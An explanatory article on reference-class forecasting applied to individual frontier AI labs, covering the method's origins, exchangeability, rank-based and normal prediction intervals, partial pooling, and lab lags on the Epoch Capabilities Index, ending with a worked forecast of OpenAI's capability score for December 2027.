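# Reference-class forecasting of individual frontier AI developers

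## What is a reference-class forecast, and what could one say about an AI developer?

Reference-class forecasting uses the outcomes of similar cases to predict how one case will turn out. Planners use it mostly to predict the cost and duration of construction projects. Forecasters can also apply it to a frontier developer, or lab, which is an organisation such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A typical question would be how capable OpenAI's best model will be at the end of 2027.

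One way to answer is to look at the data centres OpenAI is building, the research it has under way and the releases it has planned. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the company also published internal measurements of perplexity in late 2026 for a series of its models, ending with one it had not yet released. Perplexity is roughly how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A forecaster could extend the trend in these measurements to 2027. But perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On thezvi's reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, so a forecast based on perplexity alone would have wrongly predicted a standstill.

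The other way is to set OpenAI's particulars aside at first. The forecaster lists labs that were near the frontier (the best publicly measured capability of any model at a given date), records how much each lab's best model improved over the following year, and estimates where in that spread OpenAI will probably fall. This gives a range and requires no opinion about which research idea will work. It is called the outside view because it predicts from the record of similar cases, rather than from a case's own plans and causes (the inside view).

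### Where the method comes from

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, distinguished "singular" information, about the case at hand, from "distributional" information, about outcomes in similar cases. In a forecast of a new novel's sales, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of other novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable.

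In planning, this habit leads to what Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy: people underestimate how long a project will take even when they remember missing earlier deadlines. This is partly because small risks add up. A building opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or weather delays. Each problem is unlikely, but with ten independent risks of 5% each, the chance that none occurs is only about 60%. Planners who add some slack usually add too little, because the original date still anchors their estimate. Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to ask how long such projects usually take instead of imagining how the plan might fail.

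*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's own example of a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert in curriculum development to recall similar teams at the same stage. He said about 40% of them had given up, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also judged the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools made little use of the curriculum.

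This story is weak evidence. The expert's sample came from memory, and people retell the story because the outside view proved more accurate. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1977 that nobody had yet evaluated their procedures systematically. The story is still a good illustration, because the expert had both forecasts in his head but didn't connect them until someone asked. His class of cases also included abandoned projects, an outcome no one had written on a slip.

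Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, made the idea into an administrative procedure, and the UK's Department for Transport and Treasury adopted it for large transport projects in 2004. It has three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of past, similar cases, broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Obtain the distribution of outcomes in that class from credible data.
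3. Place the new case in the distribution.

Finding cases with valid data takes the most work, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). The most judgment is needed to place the case within its class, and Kahneman and Tversky offered a rule for doing so. Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type sell 4,000 on average, and the correlation between such expectations and actual sales is about 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800. The editor should predict the class average for every book if the correlation is zero, and keep the original estimate only if it is perfect. The weight given to the inside view therefore depends on how well such impressions have predicted outcomes before. A forecaster who thinks OpenAI is exceptional should move its forecast away from the class average only as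 far as that record justifies. Kahneman and Tversky also advised widening the range around the estimate towards the range for the class, since people's own ranges are usually too narrow.

Flyvbjerg gives two reasons to distrust plans. One is optimism bias, which is honest self-deception. The other is strategic misrepresentation, in which people competing for approval and funds deliberately skew their figures. Both could affect what a lab announces while it is raising money. Infrastructure plans mostly underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. A lab's statements about future capability may not err in the same direction, and a forecaster who relies on a record of outcomes does not need to assume that they do.

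Flyvbjerg concedes that a forecast from precedent may miss outcomes that lie outside all precedent, and that a suitable class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Both are obvious objections in the case of AI. Kahneman and Tversky answered the first by arguing that a forecaster with fallible judgment can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional. That is persuasive for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, but less so for someone who makes a single forecast and cares most about the extreme result. Kahneman and Tversky noted that for such decisions the range may matter more than the best estimate, which is a reason to use a reference class to forecast a range.

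### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes, and the forecast depends on which one is used. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The logician John Venn illustrated it in 1876 with a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, whose chance of living to sixty-one depends on whether one groups him with Englishmen, men of fifty or people with tuberculosis. OpenAI is a frontier lab, a young company with fast-growing revenue, a buyer of very large data centres and a competitor in a technology race. The data do not determine which of these classes the forecast should use.

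Kahneman and Tversky illustrated the trade-off with the example of a novel. The class of all hardcover novels is large, so its distribution is well known, but its members differ too much for a close comparison. Books by the same author are a natural comparison, but there are few of them and the next one may well fall outside their range. Books on the same topic could be the best compromise. For a lab, its own past models correspond to the author's earlier books, rival labs to books on the same topic, and companies in general to hardcover novels. Rival labs would be the natural choice, but there are only a handful of them.

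Changing the units can sometimes make cases comparable. Kahneman and Tversky thought that development projects in different technologies might be impossible to compare by cost but easy to compare by percentage of cost overrun. Similarly, no lab has a record at the capability level that OpenAI may reach by the end of 2027, but several labs have a record of how much they gained in a year or how many months they trailed the leader. Forecasters still have to choose a reference class, which *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* calls a matter of "both art and science". Two careful forecasters can reach different ranges without making an arithmetical error, so they should at least name the class they used and show what happens under another.

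### What to forecast, and from which cases

Four quantities cover most of what people want to know about a lab's position.

| Quantity | Usual measure | Populations that supply a record |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Epoch Capabilities Index, METR time horizon | Rival labs, the lab's own earlier models |
| Revenue | Run rate | Fast-growing companies, rival labs |
| Computing power | Chips or data-centre capacity in operation | Large construction projects, rival labs |
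| Lead over rivals | Lag, in months | Rival labs, earlier technology races |

Lag here means the months between the frontier reaching a capability level and a given lab reaching it. Large software projects are also a relevant population for questions about whether a lab will deliver on schedule.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single capability score for each model, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from the model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores carry meaning. Epoch's model gives the expected result on a benchmark as

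expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the steepness with which results rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Ten ECI points can look quite different from one test to another: between 140 and 150 the expected score on the ARC-AGI puzzles climbs from 25% to 72%, and on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML from 39% to 59%.

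The index omits what benchmarks don't measure, including price, speed and usefulness in an actual job. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field, and that developers can inflate scores by tuning models to particular tests. A single number also hides how a model's abilities vary by field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but behind it in software engineering, by 167 to 164. This loss of detail is tolerable for most purposes, since in Epoch AI's comparison the median benchmark had a correlation of 0.90 with the index, although the lowest had 0.46. Epoch AI also re-estimates all scores as new results arrive, so a forecaster has to compare labs within one edition of the index.

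METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, and the model itself may take much less or more time. When Epoch launched its index, five ECI points appeared to correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a forecast ten points too low would have understated the horizon about fourfold.

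Run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for example one month's revenue times twelve. A growing company's run rate exceeds its revenue over the past twelve months. If monthly revenue grows by 10% a month and has just reached $1 billion, the run rate is $12 billion, while revenue over the past twelve months is about $7.5 billion. Forecasters who compare a lab with other companies need to use the same revenue measure for all of them.

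### One lab, or whichever lab is best

A forecast for OpenAI is easy to confuse with a forecast for the best lab, because most published trend lines follow the frontier. In October 2026, OpenAI happened to be tied for the lead. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 169, with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. One company's release had moved the frontier about five points, and a forecast for OpenAI that simply followed the frontier would have included Anthropic's gain.

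The frontier is the best result from any lab, so a forecast for it should be higher than a forecast for a lab picked in advance. Suppose each of four labs has a 50% chance of reaching some score by a given date. The chance that at least one gets there is 94% if their results are independent, but only 50% if they always succeed or fail together. Real labs are somewhere between these cases, and the more correlated their results are, the smaller the gap between the two forecasts.

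It often helps to write a lab's future score as the frontier's score minus the lab's distance from it. A forecaster can then estimate the frontier's score from the trend of the whole field and the distance from the records of individual labs. Similarly, a lab's computing power is the industry's total multiplied by the lab's share. Bogaart and colleagues report that the industry's quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but a forecast for OpenAI also needs an estimate of its share.

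A single lab's record also rises less smoothly than the frontier, because the frontier advances whenever any lab releases a better model, while a lab's record advances only when that lab does. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon, released to the public on 13 October, scored nine points more. A forecast of the score of Google's best public model at the end of September would have depended largely on Argon's release date.

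## How does a population of cases become a range for one developer?

Suppose a forecaster chooses rival labs as the reference class and records how many index points each lab's best model gained in a year. In this invented example, five labs gained 11, 13, 15, 16 and 20 points. The forecaster wants a prediction interval for a sixth lab, which is a range that should contain its gain with a stated probability. The average, 15, is an obvious centre. How far the range extends on either side depends on what the forecaster assumes about the labs, because five numbers alone support only a weak claim.

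### Exchangeability

The weakest assumption that works is exchangeability, an idea associated with Bruno de Finetti. Cases are exchangeable if relabelling them would not change what we expect of them. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) formally defines quantities W₁, …, Wₙ as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same however we reorder them.

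If the six labs' gains were written on six unnamed cards and a forecaster had no reason to match the highest card with any particular lab, the labs would be exchangeable to that forecaster. They are not exchangeable if one lab is known to have ten times as many chips as the others, though an adjustment, such as comparing gains per doubling of computing power, can sometimes fix this. Without exchangeability of some kind, five labs' records have no definite bearing on the sixth, since it could always differ in a way that matters.

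Labs can be exchangeable without being independent. In one of Kuchibhotla's examples, each outcome is the sum of its own part and a part shared by all the cases. A published research advance that lifts every lab equally would have this effect. The labs' gains would be correlated, but swapping their names would change nothing. Exchangeability also requires more than each lab having the same spread of possible gains. If lab B copies lab A and lab C works alone, all three could have identical prospects individually, but swapping B with C would change which two labs have correlated gains.

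De Finetti proved in 1929 that an infinite sequence of exchangeable yes-or-no outcomes behaves like independent draws from a single unknown distribution. Later mathematicians extended the result to other kinds of outcome. This theorem is the usual justification for treating past cases as a sample from which we can gradually learn the distribution of the class, but it does not hold in general for a finite set. Suppose exactly one of four labs can lead the field and each has the same chance. The labs are exchangeable, but learning that one leads rules out the other three, which could not happen with independent draws. The outcomes of labs that compete for a limited supply of chips are linked in a similar way. With so few labs, assuming a distribution for the class is a modelling choice that exchangeability alone does not justify.

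### Counting ranks

Exchangeability is enough for a simple calculation. Assume there are no ties and put the n observed cases and the new one in order of size. All (n+1)! orders are equally probable, and the new case comes last in n! of them. Therefore

P(new case exceeds the highest so far) = n! / (n+1)! = 1/(n+1)

By the same argument, the new case falls below the lowest with probability 1/(n+1). What remains is the chance that it lands inside the observed range:

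P(new case falls inside the range) = 1 − 2/(n+1) = (n−1)/(n+1)

For the five invented labs, the sixth has one chance in six of gaining more than 20 points, one in six of gaining less than 11, and four in six, or 67%, of landing in between. It also has one chance in six of landing in each gap between neighbouring labs, so its chance of gaining more than 16 points is two in six. If labs tie, which can easily happen with rounded scores, Kuchibhotla breaks the ties at random and the result still holds.

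This bound holds exactly for any number of cases and requires neither a bell curve nor an estimate of an average. But the 67% is an average over possible samples. *Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that use the ranks of past errors to put a range around a forecast. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) points out that the probabilities these methods give apply to repeated draws of all n+1 cases together and are not conditional on the n cases already seen. If someone repeatedly drew five independent labs from a large population, the range of the five would contain two-thirds of that population on average. It would contain less than half of the population in about 19% of the draws and more than 90% in about 8%. A forecaster has only one draw and cannot tell how much of the population its range contains.

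Under this bound, the observed range needs 19 cases to reach 90% coverage and 39 to reach 95%, but there are far fewer frontier labs than that. Five cases can't support even a one-sided claim that the sixth lab will gain no more than some amount with 95% probability. *Design-based conformal prediction* takes the value at position 0.95 × (n+1), rounded up, in the ordered list. For n = 5 this is the sixth-smallest value, but there are only five values.

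The calculation gives no basis for widening the range by any particular amount, say to run from 5 to 25, because ranks contain no information about distance. Suppose one lab in ten makes a breakthrough and gains 60 points. A random draw of five labs would include no such lab 59% of the time, so the forecaster could easily see five ordinary gains like those above. The sixth lab would still have a 10% chance of gaining 60 points, and a range ending at 25 would miss it. To claim 95% coverage, the forecaster has to assume something that rules out populations like this one.

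### Assuming a normal distribution

The usual choice is to assume that the gains are independent draws from one normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The prediction interval is then

mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the observed cases, and t is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The square root combines two sources of error. The new lab will differ from the true class average (variance σ²), and the average of the n observed labs also differs from it (variance σ²/n). The two variances add up to σ²(1 + 1/n). The multiplier is larger than the normal curve's because the forecaster has to estimate σ by s.

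For the five labs the mean is 15. The squared distances from it are 16, 4, 0, 1 and 25, which sum to 46. Dividing by four gives 11.5, whose square root is s = 3.39. For a 90% interval with four degrees of freedom, t is 2.13. The half-width is 2.13 × 3.39 × 1.095, or about 7.9, so the interval runs from about 7 to 23.

Shortcuts with small samples make the range too narrow. If the forecaster used the normal curve's multiplier of 1.645 and left out the square root, the range would be 9.4 to 20.6 and would contain the sixth lab only about 79% of the time. A worse mistake is to report a confidence interval for the class average, here about 12 to 18. With a thousand labs that interval would have almost no width, even though one more lab would be as hard to predict as before.

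Kuchibhotla's discussion of transformations covers a subtler version of the problem. Subtracting the average of the first five labs from all six gains destroys exchangeability, because the average includes those five and leaves out the sixth. The five therefore tend to be closer to the average than a new lab would be. With five independent cases, the variance of the new lab's deviation is 50% larger than that of each of the five. The same thing happens when a forecaster fits a trend line to some labs and uses their scatter around it to estimate how far another lab might fall from it. One remedy is to fit the trend to one group of labs and measure the scatter on others, but splitting five labs leaves very few in each group.

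The normal assumption lets the forecaster state a range for any probability, including those that ranks cannot provide. The table compares it with the similar assumption that the logarithms of the gains are normally distributed, which makes gains well above the middle more likely than gains equally far below it.

| Probability | From ranks alone | Normal gains | Normal logarithms of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
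| 67% | 11 to 20 | 11 to 19 | 11 to 19 |
| 90% | none | 7 to 23 | 9 to 25 |
| 95% | none | 5 to 25 | 7 to 29 |
| 99% | none | −2 to 32 | 5 to 46 |

All three methods give nearly the same 67% range, because the data cover that region. The upper ends of their 99% ranges differ by 14 points, and the range from the normal curve includes a loss of two points, which is impossible when the measure is a lab's best score to date. Five observations are too few to tell which curve is right. A 95% range from five labs therefore depends mostly on the curve the forecaster picked, and a forecaster who publishes one should name the curve.

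### Combining a lab's own record with the class

So far the sixth lab has had no history. A real lab usually has several releases behind it, and the forecaster has to decide how far to trust them. Using only the lab's own average treats the other labs as irrelevant. Using only the class average ignores everything the lab has done. Partial pooling is a weighted average of the two:

estimate = w × (lab's own mean) + (1 − w) × (class mean)

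w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/m)

The between-lab spread τ is the standard deviation of the labs' true averages. The within-lab spread σ is the standard deviation of one lab's releases around its own average, and m is the number of its releases. Suppose the forecaster measures the annual pace of improvement at each release, with τ = 3 and σ = 4, and the lab has made four releases. The weight on the lab's own average is 9/(9 + 16/4), or 0.69. If the lab has averaged 20 points a year and its class averages 15, the forecast is 0.69 × 20 + 0.31 × 15, or about 18.5. With the same averages, the weight would be 0.36 and the forecast 16.8 after one release, and the weight would be 0.90 and the forecast 19.5 after sixteen.

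The rule has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's correction for the editor's sales estimate, but here the weight comes from two measured spreads. Gelman and Hill's chapter *Multilevel linear models* illustrates the rule with levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 homes across 85 Minnesota counties. Lac Qui Parle County had the highest average, but only two of its homes had been measured. Gelman and Hill thought the county might well be high in radon but doubted it was that high. Small samples produce extreme averages by chance, so a ranking of unpooled averages tends to put the least-measured cases at the top and bottom. A young lab with one spectacular release is in much the same position as Lac Qui Parle.

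Gelman and Hill also express the strength of the class as a number of observations. In the radon data, knowing how counties vary gave as much information about a given county as roughly five measurements there. For the invented labs, the number is σ²/τ² = 16/9, or about 1.8 releases, so a lab's own record outweighs the class from its second release onwards.

Partial pooling moves the centre of the forecast more than it narrows the range. If τ and σ are known and all distributions are normal, the 90% range for the next release is 15 ± 8.2 for a lab with no record and 18.5 ± 7.1 for the lab with four releases. Most of the uncertainty comes from variation among a single lab's releases, which a longer record does not reduce.

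Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, measured how much a close relative of this method improved predictions for 18 baseball players. They predicted each player's batting average for the rest of the 1970 season from his first 45 attempts. The estimated weight on the player's own record was only 0.21. Pulling the players' early averages towards their common mean reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, and the pooled estimate was more accurate than the player's own early average for 15 of the 18.

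One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an unusually good hitter. He started with an average of .400, pooling reduced this to .290, and he finished on .346. The method's guarantee covers total error over the whole group, and the expected error for an individual member can be several times larger than without pooling. A forecaster who cares only about OpenAI, and picked it because it is outstanding, therefore cannot rely on that guarantee.

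Pooling is still the best policy for each lab if nothing besides the scores sets it apart, so the disagreement is about exchangeability. Clemente's earlier seasons did set him apart. Efron and Morris handled such cases by limiting how far pooling could move any estimate. One limit gave .334 for Clemente and reduced the total error slightly further. A stricter limit gave him .351 but lost part of pooling's reduction in total error. Such a limit seems reasonable for a lab if evidence independent of its high scores shows exceptional strength.

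A small class also makes the weight uncertain, because the weight depends on τ, the spread of the labs' true averages, which is hard to estimate from a handful of labs. Gelman and Hill warn that with few groups the estimate of τ tends to be too high, so the method does little pooling. Even if the forecaster knew five labs' true averages exactly and calculated τ = 3 from them, a 90% confidence interval for τ would run from about 1.9 to 7.1. The weight could then be anything from 0.49 to 0.93, and the forecast for the lab averaging 20 could be anything from 17.4 to 19.6, which is a tolerable error beside a range of ±7.

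### Outcomes that either happen or don't

To forecast an event, such as a lab ceasing to train frontier models, a forecaster needs a base rate, which is how often the event occurred in the reference class. If it has never occurred, a simple count gives a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that after N years without the event, its probability next year is 1/(N+2). The rule gives poor estimates when the record is short. It gives a new lab a 50% chance of quitting in its first year if the forecaster counts in years, and 92% if they count in months.

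Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains how the researcher Tom Davidson dealt with this in forecasting artificial general intelligence. He replaced Laplace's starting value with one based on reference classes, including ambitious technologies and famous mathematical conjectures, and settled on 4% for the first year of research. The weight given to the starting value determines how quickly new evidence changes the estimate. If the estimate starts at 1 in 100, a hundred years without the event reduce it to 1 in 200 when the starting value has little weight, but only to 1 in 110 when it has ten times as much. This is partial pooling applied to events, because the class supplies the starting value and the case's own history gradually replaces it. Epoch AI cautions that the choice of reference classes was subjective and makes a very large difference to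 the result.

### Heavy tails

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve, as with cost overruns on IT projects. The average and standard deviation of a sample then depend mainly on whether it happens to include an extreme case.

Suppose the fastest of the five invented labs had gained 60 points instead of 20. The median would still be 15, but the mean would rise to 23 and the standard deviation from 3.4 to 20.8. The 90% normal interval would become −25 to 71, which includes large losses that cannot occur, even though the only change was a larger gain. If the extreme lab had been missing from the sample, the interval would have been far too narrow. The rank bound is correct in both situations, because the sixth lab still has four chances in six of falling inside the observed range. But the bound doesn't show how far outside that range a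 miss could be.

In severe cases, more data hardly helps. For example, a quantity that is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger value x with probability 1/x^1.5 has a median of 1.6 and a mean of 3, but its variance is infinite. The standard deviation of a sample therefore tends to grow with the sample size instead of settling towards a fixed value. If the exponent is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too, and the average of past cases is no guide to the next one.

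Logarithms often help with quantities that grow by multiplication, such as revenue. Gelman and Hill made one radon forecast in logarithms, and converting it back to ordinary units gave a median of 2.1 and a mean of 2.9, so forecasters need to state which one they are quoting. Whether a tail looks heavy also depends on the unit. If five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, the symmetrical range of 7 to 23 points becomes a 2.6-fold to 24-fold increase in the horizon, around a middle value of eightfold. Measured in horizons, the same labs would show a long upper tail. For revenue and time horizons, medians and percentiles are safer summaries than means.

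### What the calculation assumes

These ranges all depend on five conditions. The forecaster has to check them separately, because the formulas produce a result even when the conditions don't hold.

1. The cases are comparable. The forecaster should know of no difference between the new lab and the others that would affect the outcome, or should adjust for it.

2. Everyone's outcome is on the same measure, which means a single edition of the index and no mixing of internal models with public ones.

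3. The process is stable, so that past cases and the new one come from the same conditions. What counts as stable depends on the unit of time. Davidson's central estimate for artificial general intelligence by 2036 was 4% when he assumed a constant chance per calendar year, and 15% when he assumed a constant chance for each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing used to develop an AI system.

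4. Nobody selected the cases by their outcomes. Suppose three more labs had gained 2, 4 and 5 points, and the forecaster left them out because they were no longer near the frontier. With all eight labs in the class, the chance that the next lab gains less than 11 points is four in nine. With only the five survivors it appears to be one in six.

5. The forecaster knows how the cases depend on one another. The normal interval and the pooling weight treat labs as independent draws. The rank bound tolerates a shared influence if the new lab is subject to it too, but not if the forecaster uses this year's gains to predict next year's, when the shared influence may be different.

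## How far apart are the leading labs, and what range does that imply?

With the ECI, a forecaster can replace the invented labs with real ones. Epoch AI's edition of 1 September 2026 gives scores and release dates for models up to mid-August. On 13 August Anthropic led with 162.5 points, and OpenAI's best model had 161.7. The best models from Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese labs Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek all scored between 155 and 157.5. A forecaster can use these gaps in points directly, but people usually quote them as lags in months, and there is more than one way to convert points to months.

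### From points to months

One method, matching, measures a lab's lag from the date the frontier first reached the lab's score. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, scores 139.7. The first model to score at least that much was OpenAI's o1, released on 17 December 2024, so R1's lag was 34 days. But the frontier had risen six points in a single step, from o1-mini at 136.6 in September to o1 at 142.7, and R1's score falls in the middle of that gap. If the forecaster counts from o1-mini, the last leading model that R1 surpassed, the lag is more than four months.

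The other method replaces the steps with a trend line. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the 13 models that set a record on release since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line rises 14 points a year and passes R1's score in mid-November 2024, for a lag of 2.2 months. With a line, every gap converts at a fixed rate:

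lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

At 14 points a year, a gap of seven points is a lag of six months.

The two methods can give very different lags for the same lab. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October 2026, a level that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached by early September. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and it scored 174. Google's eight-point gap that day was a lag of almost seven months by the trend line but only a little over two months by matching, because Anthropic's release widened the gap in points without changing the date on which the frontier had passed 166.

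Matching describes the past more faithfully because it uses the dates on which real models came out, but a trend line is more useful for forecasting because it can be extended. Taking a lag from one method and applying it with the other causes problems.

Months are also a poor unit for comparing periods in which the frontier moved at different speeds. Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning, which runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises only 6 points a year, so a seven-point gap is a lag of 14 months. When DeepSeek-V2 came out in May 2024, it scored slightly less than the original GPT-4, which put it almost 14 months behind, although it was only three points below the best model at the time. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind and more than five points below the best model. The best Chinese lab's lag in months had shrunk a great deal even though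 its gap in points had grown.

### How old the matched frontier is, and how long catching up takes

If a lab's backward-looking lag is three months, it has now matched the frontier of three months ago. Its forward-looking lag, the time it will need to reach the frontier's present score, may be longer or shorter.

Grok 4 scored 146.9 when xAI released it on 9 July 2025, less than a point below the best model. OpenAI had first reached that level 2.8 months earlier, but xAI did not pass the July frontier until it released Grok 4.20 in February 2026, 7.3 months after Grok 4. Anthropic caught up in less time than its backward-looking lag. Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.6 months behind in November 2025, and Anthropic's next flagship passed the November frontier 2.4 months later.

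If the gap is G points, the frontier gains f points a year and the lab gains r, then

- the backward-looking lag is G / f years,
- the lab reaches today's frontier in G / r years,
- the lab draws level with the moving frontier in G / (r − f) years, provided r is larger than f.

If a lab trails the frontier by five points and the frontier gains 14 points a year, the lab's backward-looking lag is 4.3 months. If the lab gains 20 points a year, it reaches today's frontier in three months and draws level with the leader in ten. If it gains 14, it reaches today's frontier in 4.3 months but never draws level. Only the backward-looking lag can be calculated without assuming how fast the lab will improve.

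### How far behind each lab has been

The table gives lags in months. The first two columns of figures cover the period up to February 2026 and use a line that rises 15 points a year from April 2024, when the acceleration began according to an earlier Epoch AI analysis. The last two columns apply both methods to the September 2026 data, for each lab's best model on the day it came out. A negative number means the lab was ahead of the line.

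| Lab | Smallest lag to Feb 2026 | Largest lag to Feb 2026 | Best model to mid-Aug 2026, matching | Same model, trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 | 5.7 | 0 | −1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 11.5 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 7.1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 | 11.9 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Alibaba | 3.3 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Mistral | 4.6 | 17.8 | 16.3 | 15.1 |
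| Meta | 5.0 | 19.5 | 5.9 | 7.6 |

Much of the difference between the smallest and largest lags comes from the release cycle. A lab's lag grows by one month every month until it releases a better model. Anthropic's largest lag, 7.1 months, and its smallest, 1.2, both date from February 2025, just before and just after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A lag measured on launch day therefore understates how far behind the lab usually is.

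The range of lags also narrowed in 2026. Meta was 19.5 months behind before it released a new series of models in April, and by August every lab in the table except Mistral was within eight months of the trend line. Most of the trend-line lags exceed the matched ones because the frontier was about two points below its trend line by mid-August.

Some published lags cover groups of labs. Epoch AI first estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were an average of three months, or about seven points, behind the best models. It raised this to four months, or eight points, for the period since January 2026. These figures don't convert into each other at the trend rate of 14 points a year. At that rate, eight points take nearly seven months, and four months correspond to less than five points. It is therefore safer for a forecaster to use the gap in points from the start.

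Epoch AI estimated that Chinese labs trailed US labs by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In the September 2026 data, Chinese labs set a new national best six times between January and July, each time with a matched lag of 4.4 to 7.8 months. The lag averaged about six months over all days from late January to mid-August, including the waits between releases.

The lag also depends on the subject. Mantell and Stewart reported in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese lab Z.ai, scored 160 on a version of the ECI that covers only cybersecurity. That is between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and its GPT-5.5 from April (162), so the lag was six to seven months. The leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Mantell and Stewart cautioned that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

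### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months, as Bogaart and colleagues noted in July 2026.

Between February 2024 and June 2026, the September data show 17 changes of the leading model. Models stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks, and the shortest stay, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 16 days. OpenAI still held the lead for 80% of the days in that period, and in eight of the 17 changes it replaced its own model. The lead passed from one company to another in the other nine. Anthropic led for 15% of the days and Google DeepMind for 5%, and no other company held the lead.

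The record for models suggests that Fable 5.2 will stay on top for weeks or a few months. Forecasting whether Anthropic will be leading in a year requires the record for companies, which is much thinner. It contains only nine changes of leader among three companies, and one of them led for most of the time.

The lead has continued to change. Anthropic took it from OpenAI in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. OpenAI regained it in September with GPT-6 Astra, but Claude Opus 5.5 had tied that model by October, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) listed it and Fable 5.2 as the top two models on the index.

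Some of these changes are too small to mean much. In four of the 17, the new leader was less than one point ahead of the old one, while Epoch AI's 90% interval for a recent leading model is about six points wide.

### A forecast for OpenAI

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a forecaster wants to predict the score of OpenAI's best public model one year later. The forecaster would measure how far the rival labs have been from the trend line, extend the line to December 2027, and subtract those distances from it.

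First, the forecaster takes seven rivals as the reference class and records how many points each one's best model was below Epoch AI's line. The gaps are measured on fixed dates instead of release dates, so they include the waits between releases, as they should for a forecast about a fixed date. The last row shows OpenAI's own gaps for comparison, but they are not used in the calculation.

| Points below the trend line | 1 Sept 2025 | 1 March 2026 | 13 Aug 2026 |
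|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.2 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| xAI | 4.1 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| Alibaba | 6.3 | 10.9 | 8.1 |
| Moonshot | 10.5 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 11.6 | 9.3 |
| Meta | 18.0 | 25.0 | 9.3 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

For the second step, the line is at 168.7 on 1 December 2026 and rises 14.2 points in a year, so it reaches 182.9 on 1 December 2027.

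For the third, the August gaps run from 2.0 to 9.3 points. Subtracting them from 182.9 gives a range of about 174 to 181 for OpenAI, or roughly two to eight months behind the line. With seven cases, the rank calculation gives a 6/8, or 75%, chance that an exchangeable eighth lab falls inside the range, a 1/8 chance that it falls above, and a 1/8 chance that it falls below. The average gap is 7.4 points and the standard deviation is 2.5, so a forecaster who assumes a normal distribution gets a 90% range of 170 to 181.

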